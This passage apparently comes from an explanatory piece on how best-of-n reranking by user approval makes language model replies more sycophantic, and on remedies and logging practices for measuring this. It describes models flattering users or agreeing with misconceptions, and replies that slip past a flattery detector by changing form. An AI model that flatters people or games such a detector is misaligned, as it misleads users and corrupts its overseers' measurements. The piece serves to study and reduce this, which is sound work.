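The sum does slightly better than the filter on both helpfulness and approval, but it can let a very popular but unhelpful reply win. This could happen in Meta's training, which used a weighted combination of scores. The filter prevents such wins but gives up some average quality.

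It also matters that the filter keeps a fixed number of replies, because with a fixed pass mark, more replies pass as n grows, leaving more for the approval score to rank. In the earlier example, where a tenth of correct drafts gushed over the user, choosing by approval among all the correct drafts in a batch of 64 produced a gushing reply 73% of the time. If the system considered at most four correct drafts, picked at random, the rate could not exceed 34%.

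The first filter can have the same bias as the approval scorer. The crowdworkers behind hh-rlhf favoured agreement even when choosing the more helpful reply, so a helpfulness scorer trained on their choices might let D through. The filter would be more trustworthy if it used a checker where one exists, or raters with relevant expertise and time to look things up.

### Ratings from people other than the user

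The company could keep the reranker but train the scorer on independent raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this would make the scorer less sycophantic, but the conjecture is untested.

Sharma and colleagues suggest combining the preferences of more people or giving raters more help. Combining preferences works only if most raters already tend to prefer the correction to flattery. If each of five independent raters has a 60% chance of preferring the correction, the majority will prefer it 68% of the time. The majority will choose flattery just as often if each rater has a 60% chance of preferring that instead. Helping raters check facts is more promising for misconceptions, which they often can't recognize unaided.

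Independent raters cost money, unlike hearts and retries, and they know less about what the user wanted. They can judge whether the soup plan makes sense, but not whether a particular joke suited a conversation between friends. A company could use independent raters for advice and factual claims and keep user reactions for tone.

### What a developer should log

Whichever remedy a company chooses, it should record how often the unwanted trait appears at n = 1 and at the n it actually uses, on the same prompts. The rate among selected responses alone can't show whether the reranker or the base model is responsible. If 12% of selected responses flatter the user, the reranker may have raised the rate from 5% or lowered it from 20%.

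Comparing the selected drafts with all the drafts takes little extra computation, because the system has already generated them. For a sample of prompts, the company should save every draft with its score and have a grader label whether each one flatters the user, without knowing which was selected. The average rate of flattery across all the drafts estimates the rate at n = 1, with less noise than a single draft per prompt. If about 5% of all drafts and 7% of selected drafts flatter the user, a sample of 2,000 prompts with four drafts each would measure the difference to within about one percentage point.

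The grader should be separate from any detector used to penalize flattery. Replies that fool the detector are the most likely to be selected, so its scores would improve even if the flattery had only changed form. The log should also include length, stated confidence and, where possible, correctness, in case the remedy has strengthened another bias. The company should report results for factual questions, creative feedback and personal advice separately.

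Comparing drafts within a batch does not show how earlier selected replies influence later drafts. To measure that, the company needs a small group of randomly chosen users whose entire conversations run at n = 1.
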